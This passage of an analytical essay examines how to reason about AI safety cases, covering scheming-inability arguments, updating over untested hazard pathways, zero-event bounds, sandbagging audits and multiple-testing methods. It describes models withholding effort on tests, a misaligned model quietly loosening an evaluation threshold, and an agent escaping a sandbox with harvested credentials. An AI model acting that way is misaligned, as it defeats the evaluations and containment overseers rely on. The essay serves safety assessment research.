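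This redundancy helps much less if the remaining support is weak. Suppose a developer has 80 percent confidence that a model lacks situational awareness and, independently, 80 percent confidence that it lacks a second ability. The developer then has 96 percent confidence that at least one is missing, which falls to 80 percent on learning that the model has situational awareness. If the model must either have both abilities or lack both, confidence would instead start at 80 percent and fall to zero. Readers can't tell which of these losses to expect if a safety case reports only that at least one ability is missing.

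Such a safety case also doesn't tell staff which protection to keep. If the model lacks stealth, oversight staff are likely to catch it scheming, and the company should be slow to reduce their number. If it lacks situational awareness, the company should be careful about what information it puts in the model's prompts and memory. Staff who know only that the model lacks at least one of these abilities would have to maintain both protections, and each team might reasonably assume that the other team's protection was the one that mattered.

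Robin Bloomfield helped design both the study of two-legged arguments and the review of DeepMind's safety case. The two are compatible, because the study's benefits depend on each leg being enough to support the claim if its assumptions hold. DeepMind's two supports meet this condition if the hazard requires both stealth and situational awareness, since lacking either one would then be enough for safety. Without that premise, "lacks stealth" and "lacks situational awareness" are two parts of one argument, and both have to hold.

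A later safety case depends less on that premise. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) starts from DeepMind's case but relies heavily on controls that would limit what a capable model could do. It describes many of the defeaters as fatal to an argument from inability alone but less serious for a case that also has controls. It also says there is "a strong case" for removing the inability branch.

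If the controls were sufficient by themselves, the safety case would not need the inability branch. Keeping the branch could not make the safety claim less probable, but whoever writes the safety case would still have to answer the defeaters against that branch or accept them as residual doubts. That effort might be better spent on the controls.

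## What does a clean result show when the tests cover only some pathways?

Suppose the company tests its coding model for pathway A (help with an attack) but not for pathway B (damage by the model's own actions), and the result is clean. Before the test, the company put the chance that A is open at 10 percent and the chance that B is open at 5 percent, and treated the two as independent. If A is open, the test detects it nine times out of ten, and it never raises a false alarm. It can't detect B because the testers gave the model no tools.

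If A was closed, which had a probability of 0.90, a clean result was certain. If A was open, a clean result had a probability of 0.10, which adds 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The total probability of a clean result was therefore 0.91, and the probability that A is open is now 0.01/0.91, or 1.1 percent. The probability that B is open is still 5 percent. The probability that A or B is open has fallen from 14.5 to 6.0 percent, and most of what remains comes from B.

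The result leaves B unchanged only because the company treated the pathways as independent and knew of no incident. Under other assumptions, the same test can raise or lower B.

| What the company believes beforehand | B before | B after | A or B before | A or B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pathways are independent | 5% | 5% | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| They can't both be open | 5% | 5.5% | 15% | 6.6% |
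| B is open only if A is | 5% | 0.5% | 10% | 1.1% |
| They are independent, and an incident shows that at least one is open | 34% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

If the pathways exclude each other, evidence that A is closed makes B slightly more likely to be open. If B can be open only when A is, a clean result from a test that doesn't cover B is still strong evidence against B. In the last row, something has already gone wrong, and the clean result lowers the probability that A is open from 69 to 18 percent, which makes B the likely cause.

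The incident alone doesn't show which pathway is open, and the test alone gives no information about B. Together, they make it probable that B is open. An assessor who mistook these two gaps for the same one might think that neither result was informative.

### The floor under the disjunction

The calculation for A follows a general rule, which is easiest to state in odds. The odds on a pathway are the probability that it is open divided by the probability that it is closed. Let d be the coverage of the pathway. A clean result has probability 1 − d if the pathway is open and, without false alarms, probability 1 if it is closed. With independent pathways, each of which affects only its own tests, a clean result therefore gives

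odds after = odds before × (1 − d).

The odds on A fall from 1/9 to 1/90. The tests don't cover B, so its odds don't change. If a test has a false alarm rate of f, a clean result multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f). The red team in the earlier example had a coverage of 50 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, so its clean result reduced the odds on A only to 5/9 of their previous value.

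Under the same assumptions, if the pathways' updated probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability that at least one is open is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The probability that at least one hazard pathway is real can't be lower than the probability of any single pathway. A clean result doesn't change the probability of a pathway that nobody tested, so the overall probability can't fall below that pathway's original probability.

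| Coverage of A | Coverage of B | A after | B after | A or B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 1.1% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 99% | none | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100% | none | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

A perfect test of A would gain the company one percentage point. A test of B that misses the pathway half the time would gain it more than two points. Several small untested pathways can also add up to a high floor. Ten of them, each with a 0.5 percent chance of being open, give a 4.9 percent chance that at least one is open.

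Suppose the company still reports that "A or B" has a probability of at most 2 percent, and cites the test of A. With A at 1.1 percent, that figure is correct only if the probability of B is about 0.9 percent or less. The company may have a good reason to think so apart from the test, such as a record showing that the model has no write access, but a reader of the safety case needs to see that reason. Any limit on the whole set below the floor depends on an assumption about the untested pathways, whether or not the company has written it down.

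### Is it evidence against "A or B" at all?

If anything that lowers a claim's probability counts as evidence against it, the clean result is strong evidence against "A or B". But the company has learned nothing about B, and someone who hears of "evidence that neither pathway is open" would probably assume it had.

Goodman (1983), in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, shows that two assumptions that seem harmless would together make every statement confirm every other. The first is that a statement confirms any hypothesis from which it follows. The second, Hempel's consequence condition, is that whatever confirms a claim also confirms anything that follows from that claim. For any two statements S₁ and S₂, S₁ follows from the conjunction "S₁ and S₂", so S₁ confirms the conjunction. S₂ also follows from the conjunction, so S₁ confirms S₂. In the company's case, "A is closed" would confirm "neither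 pathway is open", and would therefore confirm "B is closed".

We have to give up one of the assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on confirmation, the hypothetico-deductive account, on which evidence confirms a hypothesis that entails it, violates the consequence condition. The account also has the awkward result that seeing a black swan doesn't confirm that black swans exist, because their existence doesn't entail that this particular bird is a black swan.

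Hempel's own theory keeps the consequence condition. In this theory, evidence confirms a generalisation if it entails what the generalisation implies about the things mentioned in the evidence. If the company words its claim as "every pathway on the list is closed", the finding that A is closed confirms that claim, and so confirms that the untested pathway B is closed. But the same finding also confirms the generalisation "every pathway is closed if the company tested it and open if the company didn't", and so equally confirms that B is open.

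Goodman invented puzzles of this kind. His best-known one concerns emeralds, which might all be green or might all be "grue", meaning green if someone examines them before a certain time and blue otherwise. He concluded that some regularities support predictions about new cases and others don't, depending on how people have used the words in past predictions. Whether or not he was right, it is hard to generalise about pathways because those on a company's list may have nothing in common except being on the list, whereas emeralds share a composition.

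Goodman held that establishing one part of a conjunction always leaves less undecided, but confirms the whole only if it also makes the other parts more credible. If a pocket holds four coins and the first one drawn is copper, it becomes more probable that all four are copper. This is only because the draw has removed one possible exception, and the next coin is no more likely to be copper than it was before.

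The philosophers Ken Gemes and Stephen Yablo developed this idea into an account of evidence that supports the rest of a claim, beyond the part already checked. The account requires knowing what the parts of a claim are, and counting everything that follows from the claim as a part includes too much. For example, "neither pathway is open" entails "either neither pathway is open or the test finds something". The clean result lowers the probability of that consequence from 94.5 to 94.0 percent, because it rules out the second alternative. A similar consequence can be constructed for almost any claim and any evidence, so if evidence had to support every consequence of a claim, almost nothing would count as evidence.

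Yablo (2024), in *Relevance without Minimality*, gives a narrower definition, for which he cites earlier work by Gemes, Fine and himself. It uses the ways in which a claim can hold. A claim X′ is part of X if and only if

- every way for X to hold implies a way for X′ to hold, and
- every way for X′ to hold is implied by a way for X to hold.

"B is closed" meets both conditions for being part of "A is closed and B is closed". The contrived consequence fails the second condition, because one way for it to hold is that the test finds something, and no way for both pathways to be closed implies that the test finds something.

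The clean result raises the probability that pathway A is closed from 90 to 98.9 percent but leaves the probability that pathway B is closed at 95 percent, so it supports only one part of the claim that neither pathway is open. If evidence for a claim must support every part of it, the result isn't evidence for this claim. But if B can be open only when A is, the same test supports both parts.

There is a related asymmetry in what makes a disjunction true or false. Either disjunct can make "A or B" true but, as Rothschild notes in discussing Yablo's theory of content, both must be false to make it false. So a tester who finds A open has established "A or B" without checking B, but one who finds A closed must still show that B is closed to refute it.

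Evidence can bear on every pathway even if some of the tests were unnecessary. The United States Senate needs 51 members present for certain business. If 52 attend, Yablo argues, all of them contribute to the quorum, even though any one of them could have been absent. Similarly, a second red-team exercise on pathway A may be unnecessary and still be evidence about A. But if the pathways are independent, no number of exercises on A provides evidence about B.

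The label matters little for the decision itself. If the company's limit for "A or B" is 10 percent, the deployment was over the limit before the test and is within it now. That change of verdict is legitimate, because B's 5 percent was always tolerable and the risk from A put the total over the limit. The stricter notion is more useful for reporting, where applying it would stop the company from presenting a result about A as support for a claim about B.

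### What if nobody has a prior for B?

The figure of 6.0 percent depends on the 5 percent that the company assigned to B before any testing. In the 1970s, the statistician Glenn Shafer built on Arthur Dempster's work to develop a theory that doesn't require such prior figures. In this theory, an analyst uses the evidence to distribute a total *mass* of 1 among claims. Mass on a claim supports that claim as a whole, and the analyst doesn't have to divide it among the states in which the claim is true. The *belief* in a claim is the total mass on claims that entail it. Its *plausibility* is 1 minus the belief in its negation.

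The clean test puts a mass of 0.9 on "A is closed". The remaining 0.1 stays uncommitted, because the test might have missed an open pathway.

| Claim | Belief | Plausibility | Probability in the original example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is closed | 0.9 | 1 | 0.989 |
| B is closed | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Neither is open | 0 | 1 | 0.940 |
| A or B is open | 0 | 1 | 0.060 |

The belief that A is closed is 0.9, but the belief that both pathways are closed is zero, because no claim that entails it has any mass. The belief that at least one pathway is open ("A or B") is also zero, and both of the claims with zero belief are fully plausible.

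In probability theory, by contrast, lowering the probability that neither pathway is open must raise the probability that A or B is open. *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory* relates this difference to the *weight* of evidence, which depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it distinguishes between the possibilities. In Dempster-Shafer theory, support for one possibility can increase without reducing support for the others. A company with no evidence about B can therefore report no belief that B is open and no belief that it is closed.

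The test result carries the same weight in both methods. Dempster's rule, which combines independent bodies of evidence, gives the same figures as the ordinary calculation if the company adds its original probabilities. For pathway A, the company would assign a prior mass of 0.9 to "closed" and 0.1 to "open". Multiplying these by the masses from the test gives 0.09 to a contradiction, where A is open according to the prior but closed according to the test. The rule discards that product and rescales the rest, which leaves 0.01/0.91, or 1.1 percent, on "A is open", as in the ordinary calculation. If the company also adds prior masses of 0.95 on "closed" and 0.05 on "open" for B, the belief that neither pathway is open becomes 0.94, which also matches.

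If it adds only the prior for A, the belief that A is closed rises to 0.989, and the belief that neither pathway is open stays at zero. The whole disagreement about the set therefore comes from the prior on B. A Bayesian who allowed that prior to be anything from 0 to 1 would get a similar result, because the probability that neither pathway is open could then be anything from 0 to 0.989.

Which treatment is better depends on where the 5 percent came from. If it summarises what happened in hundreds of similar deployments, leaving it out discards evidence. If someone chose it just to fill in a spreadsheet, a belief of zero describes what the company knows more honestly. But zero is hard to use in a decision. The company also has no test results on whether its coding model could cause a flood, so without other evidence a belief function would treat that pathway just like B.

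### Counting clean runs

The discussion so far has treated each pathway as either open or closed, but a harm that can occur may occur often or rarely. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* includes among its initial doubts that an ability to scheme might be partial, whereas DeepMind had assumed that a model either can scheme or can't. Test results are often counts, such as 3,000 runs without an incident, and these can be used to bound how often incidents occur.

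Doctors have the same problem with complications that haven't happened yet. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand addressed it in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Under their *rule of three*, if an event hasn't occurred in n cases, one can be 95 percent confident that its rate is at most about 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain the derivation. If the event has probability r in each case and the cases are independent, the probability of n clean cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The higher r is, the less likely such a record becomes. The limit is the value of r at which its probability drops to 5 percent:

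(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is meant for more than 30 cases, but even with 20 it gives 15 percent, close to the exact value of 14 percent.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on a single series.

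In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson define the n in the rule as the number of opportunities for the event, or exposures to the risk. A run in which the event could not have happened doesn't count. If the coding model completes 3,000 runs without damage, the limit on the overall rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. But if the model could have damaged a database only in runs where it had write access, the limit on the rate for pathway B in those runs is 3 divided by the number of those runs.

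| Share of the 3,000 runs that could have triggered B | Runs that count | Upper limit on B's rate in such runs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 300 | 1% |
| 1% | 30 | about 10% |
| None | 0 | no limit |

The 0.1 percent and 10 percent limits are both correct. If 1 percent of runs have write access and up to 10 percent of those cause damage, damage through B occurs in up to 0.1 percent of all runs. As long as the company uses the model the way it tested it, the overall limit holds for every pathway, including B and any that nobody thought of.

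Suppose the company finds the model helpful and starts giving it write access in half of its runs. The same test results are now consistent with damage through B in up to 5 percent of all runs, fifty times the figure in the safety case, even though the model hasn't changed. To lower the limit for runs with write access to 0.1 percent, the company would need 3,000 clean runs with write access. If only 1 percent of test runs included write access, as before, that would take 300,000 runs in total. Giving the model write access to a copy of the database in every test would reduce the total to 3,000.

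If the testers would notice only half of the harmful events, the effective number of runs halves and the limit doubles. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 prompts repeated 100 times each, the runs aren't independent and may provide little more evidence than 30 runs.

The 95 percent means that if the rate were as high as the limit, a record this clean would turn up only 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit. The limit is a worst case, and Quigley and colleagues warn that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. If each of the 3,000 runs exposed the company to all twenty pathways, adding up twenty limits of 0.1 percent would give 2 percent, while applying the rule directly to the whole set gives 0.1 percent. For comparing procedures, they suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the rate when no events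 occur in n runs. With 30 relevant runs, that is 1.3 percent, compared with a limit of 10 percent.

A probability for the rate again needs a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice when no events have occurred. For example, after 30 clean runs, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 3.1 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, also a common choice, gives 1.6 percent. After no relevant runs, both give 50 percent, which nobody would believe about a coding model and its employer's databases. The paper recommends using all the available information to form the prior because "it is better to be candid than conservative". It also warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when used in later calculations.

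### How does a company know its coverage?

Rates might also explain a coverage figure like 90 percent. If damage through B would occur in 10 percent of the runs with write access, 30 such runs would reveal it with probability 0.96. At a rate of 1 percent, the probability would be 0.26, and at 0.1 percent it would be 0.03. A test's coverage therefore depends on how often the harm occurs, and the rare harm that 30 runs would probably miss may be the more serious one.

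A company could measure its coverage of a known pathway by deliberately building models in which that pathway is open. It might prepare 20 versions of the coding model that give usable help with an attack, hand them to a red team that doesn't know which models are which, and count how many the team catches. If the team catches all 20, the rule of three applies to the misses, and the team might still overlook up to 14 percent of such models. At that miss rate, a clean result on the real model would lower the probability of A from 10 to 1.5 percent. This estimate also assumes that the planted weaknesses are as hard to find as real ones, but they may be easier to find if the people who planted them think like the people looking for them.

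Coverage can fall after someone has measured it. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case describe a misaligned model that helps write the company's evaluation software and slightly loosens a scoring threshold in a safety benchmark. The change is small enough to pass code review, and later models then face a weaker test. If such a change cut the coverage of A from 90 to 50 percent, a clean result would leave A at 5.3 percent, but anyone still using the old coverage figure would report 1.1 percent.

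### Pathways that nobody listed

No one can plant an example of a pathway that no one has thought of. The safest assumption is that a test aimed at listed pathways has zero coverage of unlisted ones, so the chance of an unlisted pathway raises the floor on the probability that at least one pathway is open. After the clean test of A, an independent 2 percent chance that some unlisted pathway is open would raise that probability from 6.0 to 7.9 percent.

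People seem to be bad at allowing for pathways that a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of reasons a car might fail to start. The diagrams had between four and eight branches, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, and one for "all other problems". The participants were quite insensitive to what the diagrams had left out. A tidy list of pathways in a safety case could make its readers and authors similarly insensitive to what it omits.

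The reviewers of DeepMind's case describe one scenario in which a safety researcher runs an evaluation in an internal sandbox, but has set it up with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The AI agent works out what it can reach, collects passwords and sensitive code, sends credentials to an outside location and establishes a foothold there. The reviewers list skill in cybersecurity and long-term planning as necessary for this, and stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary. This pathway too could therefore be open even if DeepMind's test results for stealth and situational awareness were correct. The reviewers judged the scenario moderately plausible without additional defences, and gave no probability.

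Containment has failed in practice, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so an assessor can't assign a probability of zero to escape from a sandbox. One incident at one developer isn't enough to estimate how often containment fails or to establish which abilities the agents needed.

If the company runs 3,000 evaluations for pathway A in a badly configured sandbox, each one is itself a chance for the model to reach outside systems. Even if it did, the results might all be clean for A, because the testers were checking whether the model produced attack code and nobody was watching its network connections. More testing would then lower the probability of A while giving the model more chances to cause another harm.

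Another of the reviewers' scenarios doesn't fit neatly into either of the coding model's two listed pathways. An engineer in a hurry gives an AI tool broad access to search a large codebase for security flaws. The tool writes a patch that passes every test but introduces a subtle weakness, which outsiders later find and exploit on a large scale. The outsiders got no help from the model, so this isn't pathway A. The patch damaged nothing by itself, so a team checking for destructive commands under pathway B would miss it too.

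A company can roughly estimate how much its list of pathways leaves out by checking it against other organizations' accidents. Suppose it finds records of 60 incidents in similar deployments, and every one came through a pathway on its list. By the rule of three, unlisted pathways would account for at most about 5 percent of such incidents. The comparison works only if the company wrote its list before reading the records, since a list compiled from those incidents would include all of them no matter how many other pathways it missed. It also covers only incidents that someone noticed and traced.

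## Can evaluation results show which pathway is open?

When a test of the coding model goes badly, the company needs to know what to fix. If the model gives attackers usable help (pathway A), the company can tighten its filter. If the model damages systems by itself (pathway B), the company can cut its permissions. Whether a bad result shows which fix would help depends on what other tests the company ran.

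To see this, we can match each outcome of a test suite with the set of states it leaves possible, assuming at first that the test results are always correct. This way of applying the four states to evaluations doesn't come from Vigiani or from the literature on safety cases.

Suppose the company runs a long trial on copies of its systems, with staff playing the attackers, and an alarm sounds if any pathway is open. The company may also have a separate test for A.

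| Tests | Outcome | States left | What the outcome settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | alarm sounds | A only, B only, both | "A or B", but not A and not B individually |
| Alarm only | silence | neither | both pathways are closed |
| Alarm and A-test | alarm sounds, A-test positive | A only, both | A is open |
| Alarm and A-test | alarm sounds, A-test negative | B only | B is open and A is closed |
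| Alarm and A-test | silence, A-test negative | neither | both pathways are closed |
| A-test only | positive | A only, both | A is open |
| A-test only | negative | neither, B only | A is closed |

If the alarm stays silent, both pathways are closed. If it sounds, the alarm alone is non-prime evidence because it shows that at least one pathway is open but not which. Adding the A-test identifies an open pathway. If the test is negative, B must have set off the alarm. If it is positive, A is open, but the company still doesn't know whether B is open too.

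Without the alarm, a negative A-test also leaves B undecided, because the company has no information about B. This isn't non-primeness, since "neither" is still possible and the result therefore doesn't support "A or B".

An outcome is non-prime for the two pathways exactly when it rules out "neither" but leaves both "A only" and "B only" possible. Only two of the fifteen sets of states that an outcome could leave possible fit this description. If one of a suite's tests separates "A only" from "B only", the suite can't produce non-prime evidence about A and B. A second general alarm wouldn't separate them, however reliable it was, but a test of either pathway would. In Vigiani's terms, such a test gives the company the more refined information it needs.

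With more pathways, the company needs more tests. Suppose it has twenty pathways, an alarm, and separate tests for eighteen of them. If the alarm sounds but all eighteen tests come back negative, at least one of the last two pathways is open, and the company would need a nineteenth test to find out which. It could use fewer tests by repeating the trial with half of the suspect pathways blocked, then half of those still suspect, and so on. This would find one open pathway in at most five repeats, though it might miss others.

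Real tests make mistakes, so a separating test also needs enough coverage. In the earlier example, where an incident showed that at least one pathway was open, a clean result from an A-test with 90 percent coverage left the probability of B at 83 percent. At a threshold of 95 percent, this evidence is still non-prime, because "A or B" is certain but neither A nor B alone reaches the threshold. The A-test would need at least 97.5 percent coverage for a clean result to raise the probability of B to 95 percent.

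### Does a recorded failure identify its own pathway?

One could argue that evidence of danger from evaluations is always prime, because it consists of records that each show a particular pathway. For example, a transcript might show that a model wrote working attack code, or a log might show that it deleted a database. Such a record resembles a constructive proof of "A or B", which must prove one of the two.

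This is right about a single, well-documented failure, but evaluators often report something less specific. A safety score may fall from 98 to 95, a monitor may flag 31 of 3,000 runs, or an alarm may respond to any unusual change. Either pathway, or both together, could produce any of these results. If the company kept the transcripts, it may have prime evidence but publish only non-prime evidence. An outside reviewer could then learn more by asking for the 31 flagged runs than by asking for another 3,000.

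Even a complete log can leave the pathway unclear. Suppose it shows that the model deleted a database on instructions from an employee's account. If an attacker had taken over the account, the model was helping with an attack. If the employee gave a vague instruction and the model misread it, the model made a mistake. The two pathways differ in who gave the instructions and why, which a log of the model's actions may not show.

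The argument also doesn't apply to good results. We can tell that a model is able to write attack code when it does so, but its failure to write the code doesn't show what it lacks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* makes a similar point in one of its counter-cases, where the reviewers object that the evaluations observe behaviour in specific tasks, while the safety claim is about the absence of dangerous capabilities inside the model.

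### What can explain a low score?

A model may get a low score on a test of a dangerous ability because it can't do the task, because it can but withheld effort, or because the testers failed to bring out the ability, for example by using poor prompts or leaving out a tool. Only the first explanation supports the claim that the model is safe, and a low score alone doesn't show which explanation is true.

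This example uses invented figures to show how the explanations compete. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the model can't write working attack code.

| Possibility | Before the test | After a low score |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | 60% | 88% |
| It can, but the test is too poor to show it | 6% | 9% |
| It can, but it withholds effort | 2% | 3% |
| It can, and the test shows it | 32% | 0% |

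The low score rules out the last possibility and raises the probability of each of the others by the same factor, because each would have produced a low score. The score is therefore evidence of withheld effort, as a critic might say, and also of inability, as a developer might say, in the sense that it makes both more probable. Inability is still much more probable than withheld effort. If a claim must be at least 85 percent probable to be accepted, the score supports inability. If the threshold is 95 percent, the score supports only the claim that one of the three remaining explanations is true, and the company would need other evidence against the other two to establish inability.

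DeepMind's reviewers doubt that more testing of the same kind could provide it. Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, they argue that behavioural tests of a "black box" model, whose internal workings the testers can't inspect, are not enough by themselves for such a high-stakes deployment decision. How far this holds depends on whether evaluators have a test that can distinguish the three explanations.

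### Can evaluators tell inability from withheld effort?

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, of which three were benign and two were trained to do badly on certain tests unless a hidden trigger was present. The trigger served as a separating test for the red team, since a model that scores much better with it must have had the ability all along. A blue team had to identify the two underperformers.

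The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring activity inside the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and missed one underperformer, which it named as the only model it would be confident in deploying. In a second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

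One of the benign models was a padded copy of a small model, made to look larger. The blue team already had the original small model for comparison. The team estimated a 95 percent chance that the padded copy was underperforming. This may overstate the team's suspicion, because the rules encouraged high figures. Taylor and colleagues think the team was suspicious because it expected a more capable model. The same low scores would have seemed normal from a model known to be small. To interpret a low score, an evaluator needs some idea of what the model should be able to do, which is often what the test was meant to find out.

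The red team had a similar problem. Its rules did not allow a benign model to lose more than five percentage points on any test in the contest, because there was no reliable way to verify that a weakened model had really lost an ability. When training lowered two of the benign models' scores on one test by about ten points, even the people who had trained them found it hard to show that the drop was genuine, so the red team left out those combinations of model and test.

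Training worked better than the other methods. After researchers trained them on one correct demonstration of a task, both underperformers recovered their full performance on the tasks they had been failing. If a model's score stays low after such training, withheld effort becomes a less likely explanation. But some benign models improved too, in two cases by about 10 points, so a higher score doesn't show that the model had been withholding effort. The size of the increase also isn't a reliable measure of withheld effort, since one underperformer gained about 35 points from a demonstration on a test where the hidden trigger raised its score by only 13.

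The company can base its safety decision on the higher score whether the model withheld effort or the original test was poor, because in either case the model is more capable than its first score suggested. Taylor and colleagues distinguish removing underperformance from detecting it, and recommend the training for removing it. The company would still want to know which explanation is correct, because a model that withheld effort on one test may have done so on others, while a poor prompt affects only one test.

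The contest can't show how often such methods would succeed in practice. It had one blue team and only ten models, five of them from an easier trial round. The red team had also trained the underperformers to hold back, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that withholds effort because of its own goals might be harder to restore to full performance.

Another check comes from clinical neuropsychology, where some patients exaggerate their problems. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions will score at chance level, so a score well below chance means that the person recognised right answers and avoided them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing would produce about 25 correct answers. The probability of 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,000, so such a score all but rules out inability.

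A score near 25 rules out much less. In the *Below-Chance Blindness* experiments, small language models instructed to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The check can reveal that a model is underperforming, but a model that passes may still have the ability.

### Significance tests on several pathways

Statisticians have studied a close counterpart of non-prime evidence for decades. Suppose the company updates its coding model and compares incident rates on pathways A and B before and after the update. For each pathway, the *null hypothesis* is that the rate hasn't changed. A *z-score* measures the observed change relative to the variation expected by chance. By convention, the company rejects the null hypothesis if the score is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5 percent of the time if the rate were unchanged.

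Suppose the two scores are independent and both are 1.8. Neither is high enough for the company to report a change on its pathway. But the company can test the joint null hypothesis, that neither rate has changed, by adding the squares of the scores. The sum is 1.8² + 1.8² = 6.48. If neither rate had changed, the sum would exceed 5.99 only 5 percent of the time, so the company rejects the joint hypothesis. It can report that at least one of A and B has changed, but not which one. Romano, Shaikh and Wolf (2011) give almost the same example, with two scores of 1.83, in *Consonance and the Closure Method in Multiple Testing*.

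As with the rule of three, the 5 percent isn't the probability that the conclusion is wrong. The logic is still the same as for the refused login.

Roy (1953), in *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction*, described a method that avoids this pattern, now called the *union-intersection* method. It tests each part of a joint hypothesis and rejects the whole if any test rejects its part. The joint hypothesis is true only when all its parts are true (the intersection), and it is rejected by any result that rejects at least one part (the union). The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* give the simple example of the ordinary two-sided test of whether an average has a given value, which rejects if either of two one-sided tests does.

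If the company applied this method with a cutoff of 1.96 for each pathway, it would report a change 9.75 percent of the time when there was none, because it would have two chances to be wrong. Raising the cutoff to about 2.24 brings the rate of false reports back to 5 percent.

| Scores for A and B | Sum of squares above 5.99? | Larger score above 2.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.8 | yes (6.48) | no |
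| 2.3 and 0.3 | no (5.38) | yes |

When a union-intersection test rejects the joint hypothesis, it always identifies at least one pathway. But it can miss two moderate changes that would be strong evidence when combined, while a sum-of-squares test can miss one large change. The choice between them depends on which kind of change the company expects and whether it could use a warning that doesn't identify a pathway.

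### Closed testing and consonance

The company may want to test both the joint hypothesis and its parts without increasing the overall rate of false reports. Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced a general method for this, *closed testing*, in 1976. The company rejects an individual hypothesis only if tests at the 5 percent level reject both it and every joint hypothesis that includes it. With three pathways, the company could report a change on A only after rejecting "A is unchanged", "A and B are unchanged", "A and C are unchanged" and "all three are unchanged".

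Closed testing limits the chance of any false report to 5 percent, and Romano and colleagues give a short proof. The joint hypothesis that combines all the true individual hypotheses is itself true, so a 5 percent test rejects it at most 5 percent of the time. Closed testing can't reject any of those individual hypotheses without also rejecting the joint hypothesis. The proof holds however the test results depend on one another.

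A closed testing procedure is *consonant* if, whenever it rejects a joint hypothesis, it also rejects at least one of the individual hypotheses in it. Otherwise it is *dissonant*. Romano and colleagues credit the distinction to Gabriel (1969). Consonance is essentially primeness for significance tests. Rejecting "neither rate has changed" supports the disjunction "the first rate or the second has changed", and a consonant procedure that supports this disjunction also supports at least one of its disjuncts.

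Gabriel also introduced *coherence*, which requires that a procedure that rejects one hypothesis also reject any other hypothesis that implies it. For example, if the company rejects "A is unchanged", it must also reject "A and B are both unchanged". Dissonance, unlike incoherence, isn't a logical mistake, because failing to reject "A is unchanged" doesn't mean accepting it. The company can therefore report that A or B has changed without contradicting itself.

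Romano and colleagues nevertheless argue against dissonant procedures. They describe a trial that tests whether a drug reduces headaches and whether it reduces muscle pain. If the statisticians reject the hypothesis that the drug does neither, but can't show that it reduces headaches or that it reduces muscle pain, they may conclude that it does some good without having enough evidence to recommend it for either. A dissonant procedure also uses part of its 5 percent allowance on results that never identify a specific effect. Romano and colleagues prove that, for individual hypotheses like these, a consonant procedure can always replace a dissonant one and reject all the same hypotheses, and sometimes more.

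Consonance also reduces the number of tests needed. Twenty pathways give over a million individual and joint hypotheses, but *Principles in harmony* (2026) notes that a consonant procedure needs at most one joint test per individual hypothesis, or twenty here. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) examines cancer trials that measure both overall survival and survival without the disease getting worse. Consonance can fail in such a trial, depending on how the designers allocate the permitted error, even though it seems obvious at first.

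Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, defend dissonant results in exploratory research. In their example with three hypotheses, closed testing rejects the first and also rejects the combination of the second and third, but can't reject either of those alone. A researcher who follows up the second and third can be confident that at least one is a real effect, and one who follows up all three can be confident that at least two are.

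A company looking for hazards is closer to this position than to a drug company's when it decides what to put on a label. If it learns that the update changed the rate on B or C, it can hold back the update or test both pathways further. It would be unwise to ignore the warning just because the result doesn't identify which pathway changed. Romano and colleagues accept that a diffuse effect of this kind may justify further experiments. But the company has to report the joint result explicitly. As *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, a list of rejected individual hypotheses contains all the interesting information only if the procedure is consonant. With a dissonant procedure, a table of results for each pathway could show no change on any of them and omit the finding that at least one had changed.

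### Showing that every pathway is within its limit

Finding no significant change doesn't show that the model is safe. A test with only a few runs will rarely detect a change even if there is one. To support a safety claim, the company has to start from the hypothesis that the model is unsafe and collect enough evidence to reject it.

Suppose each pathway has a limit on its rate of incidents, and the company wants to show that both rates are within their limits. It must then reject the hypothesis that A is over its limit or B is over its limit. This calls for an *intersection-union* test, which rejects the hypothesis only if a separate test rejects each part. The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* give the example of upholstery fabric, whose quality depends on more than one measure.

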